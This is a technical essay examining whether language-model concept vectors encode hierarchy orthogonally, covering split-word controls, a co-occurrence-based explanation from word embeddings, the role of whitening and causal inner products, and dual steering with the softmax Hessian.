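The formula doesn't include the number of dimensions or the length of the parent's list, so LLaMA-3-8B, which has twice as many dimensions as Gemma-2B, should give the same averages for shuffled vectors, with less scatter around them. Park and colleagues are right that −0.2 is not a chance result in 2,048 dimensions, but it measures how noisy the parent's estimate is.

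### Why the real vectors stay near zero

Real animal words have something in common, and averaging does not remove it. Suppose all of the parent's words share a component that makes up a fraction s of each word's squared length, and are otherwise unrelated. Both estimates contain this component in full, whichever words are drawn. It therefore adds the same amount to the parent's dot product with itself and to its dot product with the child, so the difference between them doesn't grow. But the parent's vector becomes longer, so the cosine moves towards zero.

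These are the expected cosines for a child with half of its parent's words:

| Common share of each word's squared length | Parent with 100 words | Parent with 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.24 | −0.24 |
| 1% | −0.18 | −0.08 |
| 5% | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| 20% | −0.06 | −0.02 |

A small common component is enough for a long list, because averaging 700 words removes nearly all the noise. The values for short lists are a little below zero even when the common component is large, so real cosines slightly below zero would not be evidence against the theorem.

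The held-out test gives the size of this effect. Let R be the average score of held-out words on the parent's vector. R is 1 in the ideal case and 0 for shuffled vectors. Under the assumptions above, the child's vector contains a fraction 0.7 + 0.3R of the parent's vector. This fraction is 0.7 for shuffled vectors and 0.97 for real categories with R = 0.9.

The split-word test largely repeats the held-out test. Because a vector built from some animal words generalises to other animal words, we can predict that the cosine will stay near zero for any child that is a typical sample of the animals. The control still shows that WordNet's categories have common components that extend to unseen words, while shuffled categories do not.

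Some of that common component may be trivial, because this test also splits tokens rather than nouns. If a noun has four tokens, the parent's sample has a 99% chance of including at least one of them, so the split removes less of the overlap than it appears to.

Suppose that every noun has four forms with a cosine of 0.5 between any two of them, and that different nouns have nothing in common. The expected cosine is then −0.13 instead of −0.24 for a child with half of the parent's tokens, and −0.05 instead of −0.10 for a child with a tenth of them. Similarity between forms of the same noun could account for about half of the difference between real and shuffled vectors. But it could not raise the cosine from −0.24 to zero, so the words must have something else in common.

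### Is any of this specific to hierarchy?

Suppose we pick half of the animal words at random and call them a child of "animal". The list might contain "cow", "eel", "wasp" and "parrot" but leave out "horse", "trout", "bee" and "eagle". No attribute sets the chosen words apart from the remaining animals, but they still share whatever all animals have in common, so the table above applies to them. With 1,000 animal words and a common share of 5%, the expected cosine is −0.04, which would appear to confirm orthogonality in the plots.

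The arbitrary half should also pass the held-out test. Its vector is close to the "animal" vector, so the words left out of the estimate would score near 1 and random tokens near 0. The half would therefore pass both main tests for a child concept, even though its vector could not distinguish its words from those of the other half.

This does not contradict the theorem, because its definition of a subordinate concept does not depend on meaning. Park and colleagues acknowledge this in their appendix and say they are mainly interested in the natural hierarchy of meanings. But the split-word control does not isolate that hierarchy, because it shows only that the parent is a real category, and the child can be any typical sample of that category.

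A real child concept could have a cosine further from zero than a random subset does. For example, mammals might have a higher average score on the "animal" vector than insects, perhaps because people more often call mammals animals. Statement (a) would then fail for both, with a positive cosine for mammals and a negative one for insects. The average score of a random half of the animals differs from the overall average only by chance. Random subsets therefore show how close to zero the cosines can get, and the theorem has to be judged by how close real children come to that limit.

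#### Parents made of unrelated categories

The pattern also appears when the parent is not a natural category. Suppose we merge 500 bird words and 500 tool words into one parent called "bird or tool". The words in each category share a component that makes up 20% of each word's squared length, and the two components are perpendicular and equally long. The parent vector is half bird and half tool, so by symmetry both children contain it equally. With separate 70% draws, the expected cosine between the parent vector and the child vector minus the parent vector is about −0.003.

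The parent "bird or tool" would pass the split-word test by a wider margin than most natural parents, and the shuffled version would fail as usual. The test detects the real categories in the word lists, but no one would put "bird or tool" in a hierarchy.

The result changes if the two categories differ in size. With 900 bird words and 100 tool words, the parent's vector is nine parts bird to one part tool. Ignoring sampling noise, the cosine is +0.62 for birds and −0.62 for tools. A bird word's vector contains almost all of the parent's vector, slightly more than the average word's does, while a tool word's contains very little.

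Families with very unequal children are therefore a much harder test than families with equal ones. In a 900-to-100 family, the cosines are still ±0.42 even if the children also have a common component as long as each child's own. To get near zero, the common component has to be much longer than the children's own components, or the estimate has to suppress the children's own components. LDA suppresses them to some extent, because it shrinks directions along which the parent's words differ.

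WordNet probably contains many families whose children differ greatly in size. If the small children in these families also have cosines near zero, that is better evidence for the theorem than the comparison with shuffled vectors, because a parent in name only would fail this test. Park and colleagues do not report cosines by child size, but anyone could compute them from their public code.

### Which controls would decide the question?

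The simplest control would compare the spread of the cosines for real children with the spread for random subsets of the parent's nouns, each with as many nouns as the child it replaces. If real children scatter no more than random subsets, the kinds of animal are as neutral with respect to "animal" as arbitrary groups of animals, as in statement (a). If they scatter much more, (a) is only a rough approximation. The shuffled baseline can't distinguish these cases because it removes the parent category as well as the child.

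A second control would use half of the parent's nouns for the parent's estimate and draw the child's estimate from the other half, keeping all forms of a noun in the same half. For random vectors, this gives an expected cosine of −0.58 when the child has half of the parent's words and −0.30 when it has a tenth. The separate 70% draws give only −0.24 and −0.10, so lists with no shared words would distinguish real categories from shuffled ones more clearly.

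Separate lists also make the noise in the parent's vector more harmful for real categories. Suppose a parent has 1,000 words and a common share of 5%, and a child with half of those words satisfies (a) perfectly. The expected cosine would be −0.11. Estimating the parent twice, from different words, removes this bias. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two estimates and c the child's estimate, all from separate nouns. If (a) holds, p₁·c and p₁·p₂ should be equal apart from random error.

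The test is to build the "animal" vector from some animals and check whether unseen mammals score as high on it as unseen animals in general. A ratio of 1 supports (a), while a ratio of 0.8 means that the mammal vector contains only four fifths of the "animal" vector. The ratio is easier to interpret than the cosine, which shrinks when the child's vector is long. However, the ratio is meaningful only if p₁·p₂ is clearly above zero, which is not the case for shuffled vectors.

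Statements (b) and (c) need a different comparison, because shuffled vectors give a baseline of zero for them, just as unrelated vectors do. The parent's dot products with two shuffled children are equal on average. This holds for whole lists, separate 70% draws and fully separate lists.

One can still test (b) with the scores themselves. Unseen mammals and unseen birds should both score near 1 on the "animal" vector, while unrelated concepts should score near 0. To test (c), one would also score the mammals and birds on the "plant" vector. (c) requires only that the two groups have equal averages there, while the exact theory requires both averages to be zero. Doing this for every pair of siblings would extend the evidence beyond the hand-checked animal example.

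Nobody appears to have published any of these controls for the cosines. Nava and Wyart used random parents and shuffled vectors as their baselines, and neither keeps the real parent while replacing the child. They came closest to the random-subset control in a different measurement, which compares the main directions of variation in small WordNet trees with the directions their theory predicts. For each tree of 15 concepts, they shuffled the 15 vectors among the positions in the tree. The real arrangement matched the prediction better than the shuffled ones, so Gemma's vectors carry some information about where a word belongs within a family.

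## Could word co-occurrence alone produce the pattern?

Writers tend to mention related things close together, so "bird" appears near "animal" more often than near "flower". Nava and Wyart (May 2026) argue that such co-occurrence alone can give word vectors roughly the geometry that Park and colleagues found in Gemma-2B. They measured how often nouns co-occur in Wikipedia, worked out which vectors a simple word-embedding model would learn from those counts, and compared them with Gemma's unembedding vectors.

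### Co-occurrence falls with distance in WordNet

They used the November 2023 English Wikipedia, excluding articles with fewer than 500 words. They deleted every word that is not a WordNet noun, then counted pairs of nouns within 16 places of each other in the remaining text. Adjacent nouns counted 16 times as much as nouns 16 places apart. Because the other words were deleted, the window spans much more than 16 words of the original text.

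Common words co-occur often simply because they are common. Nava and Wyart therefore compare each count with chance, using the normalised co-occurrence

M*(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i) P(j)] / ½[P(i, j) + P(i) P(j)]

Here P(i, j) is the share of all counted pairs that consist of the words i and j, and P(i) P(j) is the share expected if words were paired at random. M* is 0 when the two shares are equal and lies between −2 and 2.

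They then built a tree of 11,735 concepts from WordNet's nouns, with one word for each concept, and sampled 5,000 pairs at each distance from 0 to 6 links. The average M* fell roughly exponentially with distance. They fitted the curve 1.967·e^(−1.235·distance), in which each further link multiplies the value by 0.29. The table gives the fitted averages, with example pairs from a small tree in which organism branches into plant and animal, plant into flower and tree, and animal into bird and fish. The last column converts each average into a ratio to chance.

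| Links apart | Example | Fitted M* | Co-occurrence relative to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | bird, bird | 1.967 | 120 times |
| 1 | bird, animal | 0.572 | 1.80 times |
| 2 | bird, fish | 0.166 | 1.18 times |
| 3 | bird, plant | 0.048 | 1.05 times |
| 4 | bird, flower | 0.014 | 1.01 times |

Pairs only a few links apart also tend to have a more specific common ancestor, which might have explained the decay in M*. Nava and Wyart grouped pairs by the depth of their closest common ancestor, and M* still fell with distance within each group.

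The averages are well measured, but individual pairs can be far from them. "Cat" and "dog" are four links apart in WordNet, through feline, carnivore and canine, and they surely co-occur much more than 1% above chance. Nava and Wyart's theory ignores these deviations and uses the average curve.

### From counts to vectors

Word2vec, which Mikolov and colleagues published in 2013, reads a text and adjusts its vectors so that words that occur near each other get a high dot product and randomly chosen pairs get a low one. It keeps two vectors per word, one for the word itself and one for the word as a neighbour. Levy and Goldberg (2014) proved in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* that, if the vectors have enough coordinates, each dot product settles at the logarithm of P(i, j) / [P(i) P(j)] minus a constant. The vectors reflect only how often pairs of words co-occur in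 the text.

Word vectors have only a few hundred coordinates for a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words, so they can only approximate these logarithms. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) works out which approximation training finds for a simplified word2vec, with one vector per word and a polynomial in place of the original training objective. Training this model minimizes the total squared error between the vectors' dot products and the entries of the matrix M*. After training on the same two billion tokens of Wikipedia, the simplified model did almost as well as word2vec on a standard test of analogies such as man to woman and king to queen, solving 65.1% of the problems compared with 68.0%. Vectors fitted directly to the logarithms solved only 8.4%.

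The best approximation comes from the eigenvectors of M*. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per word, that multiplication by M* only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Word vectors with d coordinates come from the d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. A word's first coordinate is its entry in the first scaled list, its second is its entry in the second, and so on.

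Nava and Wyart applied this recipe to their Wikipedia counts instead of running word2vec. They kept 2,048 coordinates to match Gemma. The measured M* has negative eigenvalues, which no set of vectors can reproduce, so they dropped those and confirmed that the decay with distance remains.

### Seven words worked through

Suppose M* depended only on distance and followed the fitted curve exactly. If we keep every eigenvector, M* is then the Gram matrix of the vectors for the small tree, meaning the table of all their dot products.

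| | organism | plant | animal | flower | tree | bird | fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| organism | 1.967 | 0.572 | 0.572 | 0.166 | 0.166 | 0.166 | 0.166 |
| plant | 0.572 | 1.967 | 0.166 | 0.572 | 0.572 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| animal | 0.572 | 0.166 | 1.967 | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0.572 | 0.572 |
| flower | 0.166 | 0.572 | 0.048 | 1.967 | 0.166 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| tree | 0.166 | 0.572 | 0.048 | 0.166 | 1.967 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
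| bird | 0.166 | 0.048 | 0.572 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 1.967 | 0.166 |
| fish | 0.166 | 0.048 | 0.572 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.166 | 1.967 |

One eigenvector is easy to find by hand. Give flower the value 1, tree the value −1 and every other word 0. Multiplying the matrix by this list subtracts the tree column from the flower column, which leaves 1.801 for flower, −1.801 for tree and 0 elsewhere, because every other word is equally far from both. The list has only been stretched, by a factor of 1.801. These are the four eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, scaled to length 1:

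| Eigenvalue | organism | plant | animal | flower | tree | bird | fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.47 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 2.71 | 0 | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0.39 | 0.39 | −0.39 | −0.39 |
| 1.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |

The top eigenvector gives every word a positive value. The next separates plants from animals, and the two after that separate flower from tree and bird from fish. The other three, with eigenvalues 1.73, 1.20 and 1.06, contrast words at different levels, such as organism with the four most specific words.

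Nava and Wyart prove that this happens in any full binary tree, where every word above the bottom level has two children. In their Theorem 1, the eigenvectors can be chosen so that each one either has the same value for all words on the same level or belongs to one branching point. An eigenvector of the second kind is zero outside the branch below that point and takes opposite values on the branch's two sides. The proof generalises the flower and tree calculation. Swapping the two sides of a branch changes no distances, so the contributions from the two sides cancel for every word outside the branch.

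Theorem 2 orders the eigenvectors by eigenvalue. If the curve is positive everywhere, the largest eigenvalue belongs to an eigenvector with only positive values. If the curve also falls with distance, the main eigenvector of each split has the same sign within each side, and a split higher in the tree has a main eigenvalue at least as large as one lower down. In the example, the main eigenvalues are 2.71 for the split between plants and animals and 1.80 for each of the finer splits. Vectors with only two coordinates would therefore separate plants from animals but give "flower" and "tree" the same vector. The theorems don't require the curve to be exponential, and they extend to trees with any fixed number of children per word.

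Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) had already shown, in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, that a network trained on labelled items learns the distinction between animals and plants before finer ones, because that distinction accounts for more of the training data. Nava and Wyart get a similar order from unlabelled text.

### Testing the order in word2vec and Gemma

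To see whether real vectors have this structure, Nava and Wyart sampled full binary trees of 15 words from WordNet, with three levels below the root. Only 21 root concepts allowed such trees, and Nava and Wyart sampled up to 5,000 from each. For every tree, they computed one Gram matrix from the fitted curve, one from the word2vec-style vectors and one from Gemma's whitened unembedding vectors.

They compared the matrices with a measure called g(k), which is the sum of the squared dot products between each of the k leading eigenvectors of the real matrix and each of the k leading eigenvectors of the theoretical one, divided by k. It equals 1 if the two sets span the same space. Each eigenvector has 15 entries, so random sets of k orthogonal directions would give k/15 on average. All 15 eigenvectors together span the whole space, so g(15) is always 1 and only smaller values of k are informative.

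The measure compares whole spaces because the eigenvectors for splits on the same level have equal eigenvalues and can mix. In the seven-word example, slight noise could replace the last two eigenvectors with "flower and bird against tree and fish" and "flower and fish against tree and bird". Each would have a squared cosine of only 0.5 with its theoretical counterpart, but g(4) would still be 1.

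Two shuffles served as baselines. The global shuffle reassigns vectors to words across the whole vocabulary, so a tree may contain the vectors of 15 unrelated nouns. The within-tree shuffle is stricter because it keeps the tree's own 15 vectors and only rearranges them. It preserves whatever the 15 words have in common, including an eigenvector whose entries all have the same sign.

Both the word2vec-style vectors and Gemma's vectors matched the theory better than either baseline did. This held for trees rooted in "organism" and "cognition" and in the summary over all 21 roots. With smaller, seven-word trees, 144 roots qualified, and most still matched the theory better than the within-tree shuffle did. The match did not require whitening. It was much weaker in the middle layers of Gemma and of a small LLaMA model.

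A curve that falls as a power of distance, rather than exponentially, also beat the baselines. The tests therefore support the idea that similarity between vectors falls with distance in WordNet, but they provide little evidence about the exact shape of the curve.

They also don't isolate co-occurrence as the cause in Gemma, because the theoretical matrix comes from WordNet distances, and any process that made related words similar would match it well. A sharper test would check whether the co-occurrence counts and Gemma's vectors deviate from the tree in the same way. If "cat" and "dog" co-occur far more than their distance in the tree suggests, and Gemma's vectors for them are also unusually similar, that would link the vectors to the counts much more directly. Nava and Wyart show the word2vec and Gemma matrices side by side for one tree of organisms but do not measure whether the two deviate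 from the tree in the same way.

### The right-angle test on vectors without a language model

Nava and Wyart ran the test of statement (a) on both Gemma and vectors built only from the fitted curve. They kept the split-word LDA estimates of Park and colleagues.

The curve-built vectors, like Gemma's, gave cosines close to zero. These vectors contain no noise, yet the cosines were not exactly zero. The curve-built vectors also scored held-out words higher than random words, though with more scatter than Gemma's. Random parents and shuffled vectors again gave cosines further from zero.

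The seven-word tree shows where such values come from. Represent each concept by the average of its words, so that "animal" is the average of animal, bird and fish. These are the cosines:

- animal against bird minus animal: −0.04
- organism against animal minus organism: −0.02
- plant, as a false parent, against bird minus plant: −0.56

Statements (b) and (c) hold exactly in this tree for any curve. Swapping "bird" and "fish" changes no distances, so "animal" must have the same dot product with "bird" as with "fish", and so must "plant".

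However, we can't attribute the small values for (a) to co-occurrence, because set inclusion alone would give exactly zero if the seven words were unrelated. Co-occurrence can make a difference only if the tree is larger and the words are drawn separately.

A parent with ten children, each with nine children, has 100 words if we leave out the parent's own name. Each child has ten words, including its own name. With mean estimates and separate 70% draws, the expected cosines are roughly as follows.

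| Parent and word vectors | Expected cosine in (a) |
|---|---|
| real parent, vectors from the fitted curve | −0.05 |
| real parent, unrelated word vectors | −0.10 |
| distant concept of the same size as parent, vectors from the fitted curve | −0.35 |

The value of −0.05 looks close to orthogonality next to the random-parent baseline, but it is only halfway between zero and the value for unrelated words in the same lists. The random-parent baseline makes any model look good because its construction shifts it away from zero. Lee and colleagues raise this objection to the original experiment, saying the contrast mostly shows that a random concept's vector has nonzero length.

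The vectors that Nava and Wyart tested probably do better than −0.05. They use only 2,048 eigenvectors for a much larger vocabulary, which discards many of the finest splits and makes the vectors of closely related words more alike. The LDA estimate also gives more weight to what a concept's words share.

The phrase "purely co-occurrence-driven" overstates how much of this experiment comes from co-occurrence. Only the two numbers in the fitted curve come from Wikipedia, while the whole tree comes from WordNet. It would have been natural to test the vectors computed from the actual counts, because any hierarchy in them would have to come from the text. However, the paper reports the cosine only for the vectors built from the curve and for Gemma.

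### Is a special mechanism for hierarchy needed?

The evidence supports Nava and Wyart's conclusion that the geometry need not reflect a mechanism specific to hierarchies. The cosine in statement (a) is near zero whenever the vectors for a category's words have enough in common, and they will if related words tend to co-occur. We therefore can't tell from the cosines whether Gemma does anything more elaborate.

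Their closing remark, that the organisation "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it", goes further than the experiments, which show that co-occurrence could produce the geometry, not that it did so in Gemma. A language model learns to predict the next word from all the text before it, which involves much more than counts of word pairs. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) comes closer to this kind of training with a simplified model in which concepts emerge as principal components of the training data's statistics. Nava and Wyart leave the extension to full transformers open.

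Better evidence for the general approach comes from other kinds of words. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), including Nava and Wyart, explain why language models place the twelve months on a circle. How often two months co-occur depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year, and this symmetry yields a circle in both word embeddings and language models. The researchers then deleted every sentence that mentions two months together. The circle survived in embeddings of moderate size, because many other words also follow the seasons and carry the same information.

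Similar arguments now cover several patterns. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Karkada and colleagues, 2025) derives the arithmetic of analogies from co-occurrence. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) treats symmetry in general, and it predicts the positions of the 24 major and minor chords in embeddings of Bach's chorales with an average cosine of 0.98. Its main theorems require that, for any two words in a family, some symmetry maps one to the other. In a tree, no symmetry maps "plant" to "flower", so Nava and Wyart needed a separate proof that treats the levels together.

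The deletion experiment could be adapted to hierarchies. One could remove the sentences that mention a concept together with its parent, or rearrange the text so that made-up families of words co-occur, and then check whether the geometry changes accordingly. Nava and Wyart do neither, and their evidence is the agreement between the vectors and theory.

The theory also simplifies WordNet's categories in several ways. Each word has one vector and one place in the tree. Nava and Wyart chose for each concept the word that people use most consistently in that sense, but the Wikipedia counts still include every use of a string, whatever its meaning. The theorems also require sibling branches to have the same shape. The exact separation into splits fails for irregular trees, which Nava and Wyart treat as disturbed versions of regular ones. The theorems therefore don't cover families with one large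 child and several small ones, which are the hardest test for (a).

### What remains of the functional account

Where the geometry comes from is a separate question from whether the model uses it. Adding "animal minus plant" to Gemma's context embedding makes animal words more likely relative to plant words, however the vector arose. Park and colleagues' theorem states what follows if concept vectors with certain effects exist, but it does not cover how training would produce them. Training picks up co-occurrence statistics because they help predict the next word, so the geometry could come from those statistics and still be used by the model.

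The accounts do differ in what they imply for words outside a category. In an exact hierarchy, every word that is not an animal scores 0 on the "animal" vector. With the fitted curve, on a scale where the average animal word scores 1, the seven-word tree gives "organism" 0.32, "plant" 0.09 and "flower" 0.03. Co-occurrence therefore implies that scores fall gradually with distance from the category, whereas the functional definition implies that they drop straight to 0. Plotting the scores of Gemma's words against their distance from a category could distinguish the two. Neither team reports such a plot, but the similar vectors that Park and colleagues found for sibling concepts such as "bird" and "mammal" suggest a gradual fall.

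## Does the result depend on how angles are measured?

In Gemma-2B, the right angle between a parent's vector and the child-minus-parent vector depends on how angles are measured. Park and colleagues repeated the test of statement (a) on the WordNet nouns using the ordinary dot product, with unembedding vectors that were centred but not whitened. The cosines between the parent and child-minus-parent vectors were no longer close to zero. Nava and Wyart's comparison of eigenvectors did not need whitening, so the tendency of related words to have similar vectors seems robust.

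The comparison lacks a shuffled baseline, which makes it less informative. If word vectors are random draws from a normal distribution, a parent's average is independent of the step from it to a child, so their cosine varies around zero as much as the cosine of two random tokens. After whitening, the standard deviation of that cosine is 0.022 in 2,048 dimensions. Without whitening, a few directions may account for much of the variance. If one direction accounted for a fifth of it and the rest were spread evenly, the standard deviation would be about 0.16. Cosines away from zero without whitening could mean that the ordinary dot product does not capture the hierarchy, or only that Gemma's raw vectors vary mostly along a few directions.

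### How the same vectors gain and lose a right angle

Suppose word vectors have two coordinates that are uncorrelated across the vocabulary, with variances 4 and 1. Whitening halves the first coordinate, which is equivalent to keeping the original vectors and replacing the dot product u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ with u₁v₁/4 + u₂v₂.

Let animal = (2, 1) and mammal = (0, 2), so that mammal minus animal is (−2, 1). The table also includes an unrelated vector, (−1, 2).

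| Pair | Cosine, ordinary dot product | Cosine after whitening |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) and (−2, 1) | −0.60 (127°) | 0 (90°) |
| (2, 1) and (−1, 2) | 0 (90°) | 0.51 (59°) |

Whitening makes one pair of directions orthogonal and the other pair no longer orthogonal, but it does not change the model's predictions. For instance, whitening changes a context embedding from (1, 1) to (2, 1), and the score of "animal" is 3 before and after.

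For any two vectors, there is an inner product that makes them perpendicular, unless one is a multiple of the other. In any tree of concepts, each concept's vector can be written as the root's vector plus the steps down to it. If no step is a weighted sum of the others, some inner product makes all the steps perpendicular to each other, and all four statements then hold exactly. Gemma has 2,048 dimensions and there are only 593 noun concepts, so someone free to choose the inner product could probably make even a nonsense tree satisfy the theorem.

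Whitening avoids this problem because Park and colleagues compute it from the whole vocabulary and use no word lists, so they could not have tuned it to WordNet. The strength of the test still depends on the reasons for choosing whitening in advance.

### From the definition to the inverse covariance

A causal inner product puts the directions of causally separable concepts at right angles. One could try to find such an inner product by estimating the directions of thousands of concepts, but Park, Choe and Veitch consider this infeasible and use the statistics of the vocabulary instead. The inner product of u and v has the form uᵀMv, where M is an unknown matrix.

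1. Take as many concepts as there are dimensions, all causally separable from one another. Scale their reading directions to length 1 and make them the columns of a matrix G. Since the columns are perpendicular under M, GᵀMG is the identity matrix, and so M⁻¹ = GGᵀ.
2. Under a causal inner product, multiplying a concept's reading direction by M gives its steering direction. The steering directions are therefore the columns of MG.
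3. Draw a token at random, with equal chances for every token in the vocabulary. Assume that its dot products with the steering directions of two causally separable concepts are uncorrelated. Then GᵀM Cov(γ) MG is a diagonal matrix, which they call D⁻¹.
4. Combining these equations gives Cov(γ) = GD⁻¹Gᵀ. If D is the identity, then Cov(γ) = GGᵀ = M⁻¹, so M is the inverse of the covariance matrix.

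Using the inverse covariance as M amounts to whitening the vectors and taking ordinary dot products.

Step 3 assumes, roughly, that learning a random word is French tells us little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Park, Choe and Veitch count vocabulary entries rather than words in running text, where language and gender might be correlated by accident. This avoids one source of correlation, but the two could also be correlated in a vocabulary, because French has separate feminine forms for many nouns that have a single form in English.

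They also ran a check on LLaMA-2, a Meta model with seven billion parameters and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The dot products were uncorrelated for separable concepts and correlated for others. This adds little, because when M is the inverse covariance, the covariance of the two dot products equals the inner product of the two concept directions. The check therefore repeats the test of whether those directions are perpendicular.

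### The free choice in step 4

Step 4 sets D to the identity, and Park, Choe and Veitch say they have no principle for picking this value. An inner product in d dimensions has d(d + 1)/2 free parameters, and requiring d concepts to be perpendicular to each other fixes d(d − 1)/2 of them. That leaves d free, or 2,048 for Gemma-2B.

This freedom does not affect the angles between the d concepts, but it does affect statement (a). In the two-dimensional example, if the first axis is male/female and the second is English/French, the ordinary dot product and the whitened one both make the axes perpendicular. The coordinates are also uncorrelated, so both products satisfy the definition and the assumption. But the angle between the animal vector and the step towards "mammal" is 127 degrees under the ordinary dot product and 90 degrees under the whitened one. The definition covers only separable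 concepts, so it does not determine which angle is right.

The earlier calculation with nested word lists also favours whitening, because its exact vectors satisfy (a) almost perfectly after whitening. Other choices of D do not guarantee this.

Whitened angles also do not depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. A change of coordinates that preserves the model's predictions can change the ordinary cosines between vectors, but not the whitened ones, because the covariance matrix changes along with the vectors. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. Anyone who treats two models with identical predictions as the same should not make claims about ordinary angles. But any fixed weighting of the tokens gives angles that don't depend on coordinates, so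 this argument doesn't favor weighting tokens equally.

### What the evidence for whitening looks like

Park, Choe and Veitch tested the estimated inner product on 27 contrasts in LLaMA-2, including verb forms, male/female, country/capital and pairs of languages. Most contrasts were nearly perpendicular. The exceptions formed groups that make sense, such as the ten verb contrasts.

The researchers were surprised that the ordinary dot product also did fairly well in LLaMA-2. They suggest that initialisation or some side effect of training may have left the vectors spread about evenly. Even so, under the ordinary dot product, frequent/infrequent was far from perpendicular to many contrasts it should be separable from, and whitening reduced these overlaps. In Gemma-2B, the ordinary dot product did not capture the meanings at all, while the whitened one did. This may be because Gemma uses the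 same vectors to read tokens and to score them.

The right angle between parent and step may therefore depend on whitening more in some models than in others. Park and colleagues report the comparison without whitening only for Gemma-2B, though they ran the other noun tests on LLaMA-3-8B as well.

### Does the definition permit too much?

No inner product gives zero for every pair of distinct vectors, so Golechha and colleagues are wrong to object that the definition of a causal inner product would allow one. If nonzero vectors a and b are perpendicular, the inner product of a with a + b equals the inner product of a with itself, which is positive. Gemma's 256,000 token vectors cannot all be mutually perpendicular either, because a 2,048-dimensional space can contain at most 2,048 mutually perpendicular nonzero vectors.

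A weaker version of the objection still holds. The definition requires separable concepts to have perpendicular directions, but it does not require related concepts to have overlapping ones. An inner product that made nearly all tested concepts nearly perpendicular would satisfy it, and whitening tends to do this to unrelated vectors. Finding that male/female is perpendicular to English/French is therefore weak evidence, and pairs that should not be perpendicular are a better test. Under the whitened product in LLaMA-2, English/French overlaps strongly with French/German and French/Spanish but hardly at all with German/Spanish, which shares no language with it. The ordinary dot product showed little of this pattern, so whitening does more than make all directions nearly perpendicular.

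Their other objection is that steering in both directions is impossible under a transformation that makes opposites look perpendicular. This does not hold for contrasts, because the vector for female/male is the vector for male/female with its sign reversed, so the two have a cosine of −1 under every inner product. For separate vectors such as "joy" and "sadness", the remedy is again to steer along their difference.

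The angle between two vectors also has no direct effect on steering, because the vector we add to the context embedding determines the change in each token's score, however we measure angles. The inner product matters earlier, when we use it to convert a reading direction into a steering direction. Park, Choe and Veitch do this by multiplying the reading direction by the inverse covariance. For the prompt "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", adding a small amount of the resulting male/female vector left "king" as the most likely next token, and a large amount made it "woman". In between, the most likely token was "her", which doesn't fit the sentence, so the vector had changed more than gender.

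### Why the natural geometry depends on the text

*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) takes up this problem. Park, Choe and Veitch, three of the four people who wrote it, also wrote the paper on hierarchies. It argues that two context embeddings should count as close if they lead to similar predictions, and it measures the difference between predictions by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average of log(*p*/*q*) over all tokens, weighted by *p*, where *p* and *q* are a token's probabilities under the first and second predictions.

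The geometry follows from the softmax normaliser, the sum by which softmax divides. Its logarithm is

A(λ) = log Σ exp(λ · γ(y)).

The gradient of A, the vector of its first derivatives, is the average unembedding vector, weighted by the model's next-token probabilities. The Hessian H, the matrix of A's second derivatives, is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors under the same weights. For a small step δ in the context embedding, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is about ½δᵀHδ. Under this measure, H determines how long steps are and which are perpendicular to each other, and it changes from text to text.

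Suppose a step raises the score of "mother" by 1 and leaves all other scores unchanged. If "mother" had a probability of 50%, it rises to 73%. If it had a probability of 0.1%, it rises to only 0.27%, and the predictions hardly change. Under the fixed inner product, the step has the same length in both cases. Under the Hessian, its squared length is the variance p(1 − p), where p is the probability of "mother" before the step. This is about 250 times as large in the first case.

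Whitening is a special case of this geometry. If the context embedding is zero, every token gets a score of zero and therefore the same probability, so the Hessian equals the covariance matrix that whitening uses. The causal inner product thus measures angles as if all 256,000 tokens were equally likely to come next, whereas after a real text a few tokens usually receive most of the probability.

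### Dual steering

Researchers often train a linear probe, which predicts whether a concept is present from its dot product with the context embedding, and then steer the model by adding the probe's vector to the embedding. Park, Nief and colleagues call this Euclidean steering. They point out that a probe is used to read embeddings, so it belongs to the space of unembedding vectors, and that adding it to a context embedding is justified only if the geometry is flat.

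Dual steering adds the probe's vector to the average predicted unembedding vector instead, and then looks for the context embedding that produces the new average. In small steps, this means solving

H Δλ = εβ

where β is the probe's vector, ε is a small number and Δλ is the change in the context embedding. After each step, H has to be computed again. Apart from this updating, the recipe is the one from 2023, with the covariance for the current text in place of the covariance for the whole vocabulary.

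Dual steering finds the context embedding whose predictions have the smallest KL divergence from the original predictions among all embeddings with a given probe score, if such a minimum exists. If the probabilities also factor into one part for the concept and another for everything else, this embedding changes the second part the least. For example, after "He is my", steering from male to female should move probability from "father" to "mother" and leave the probability of "friend" unchanged.

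H often has no usable inverse. If a model gives nearly all its probability to "father" and "uncle", H contains no variation along the direction from "father" to "mother". The researchers therefore add a small multiple of the identity matrix to H, so the embedding first moves towards less certain predictions. They also approximate H from the 20,000 most likely tokens.

They tested the method on Gemma-3-4B, a 2025 language model from Google, and on MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches images with captions. For Gemma, they used embeddings from 10,000 passages of web text and four contrasts: three changes of verb form and a change from English to French. Both kinds of steering reached the target concept, but dual steering did better on all three measures of side effects: how much probability stayed on the relevant word pairs, how far the other probabilities moved, and how much the ranking of the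 other tokens changed.

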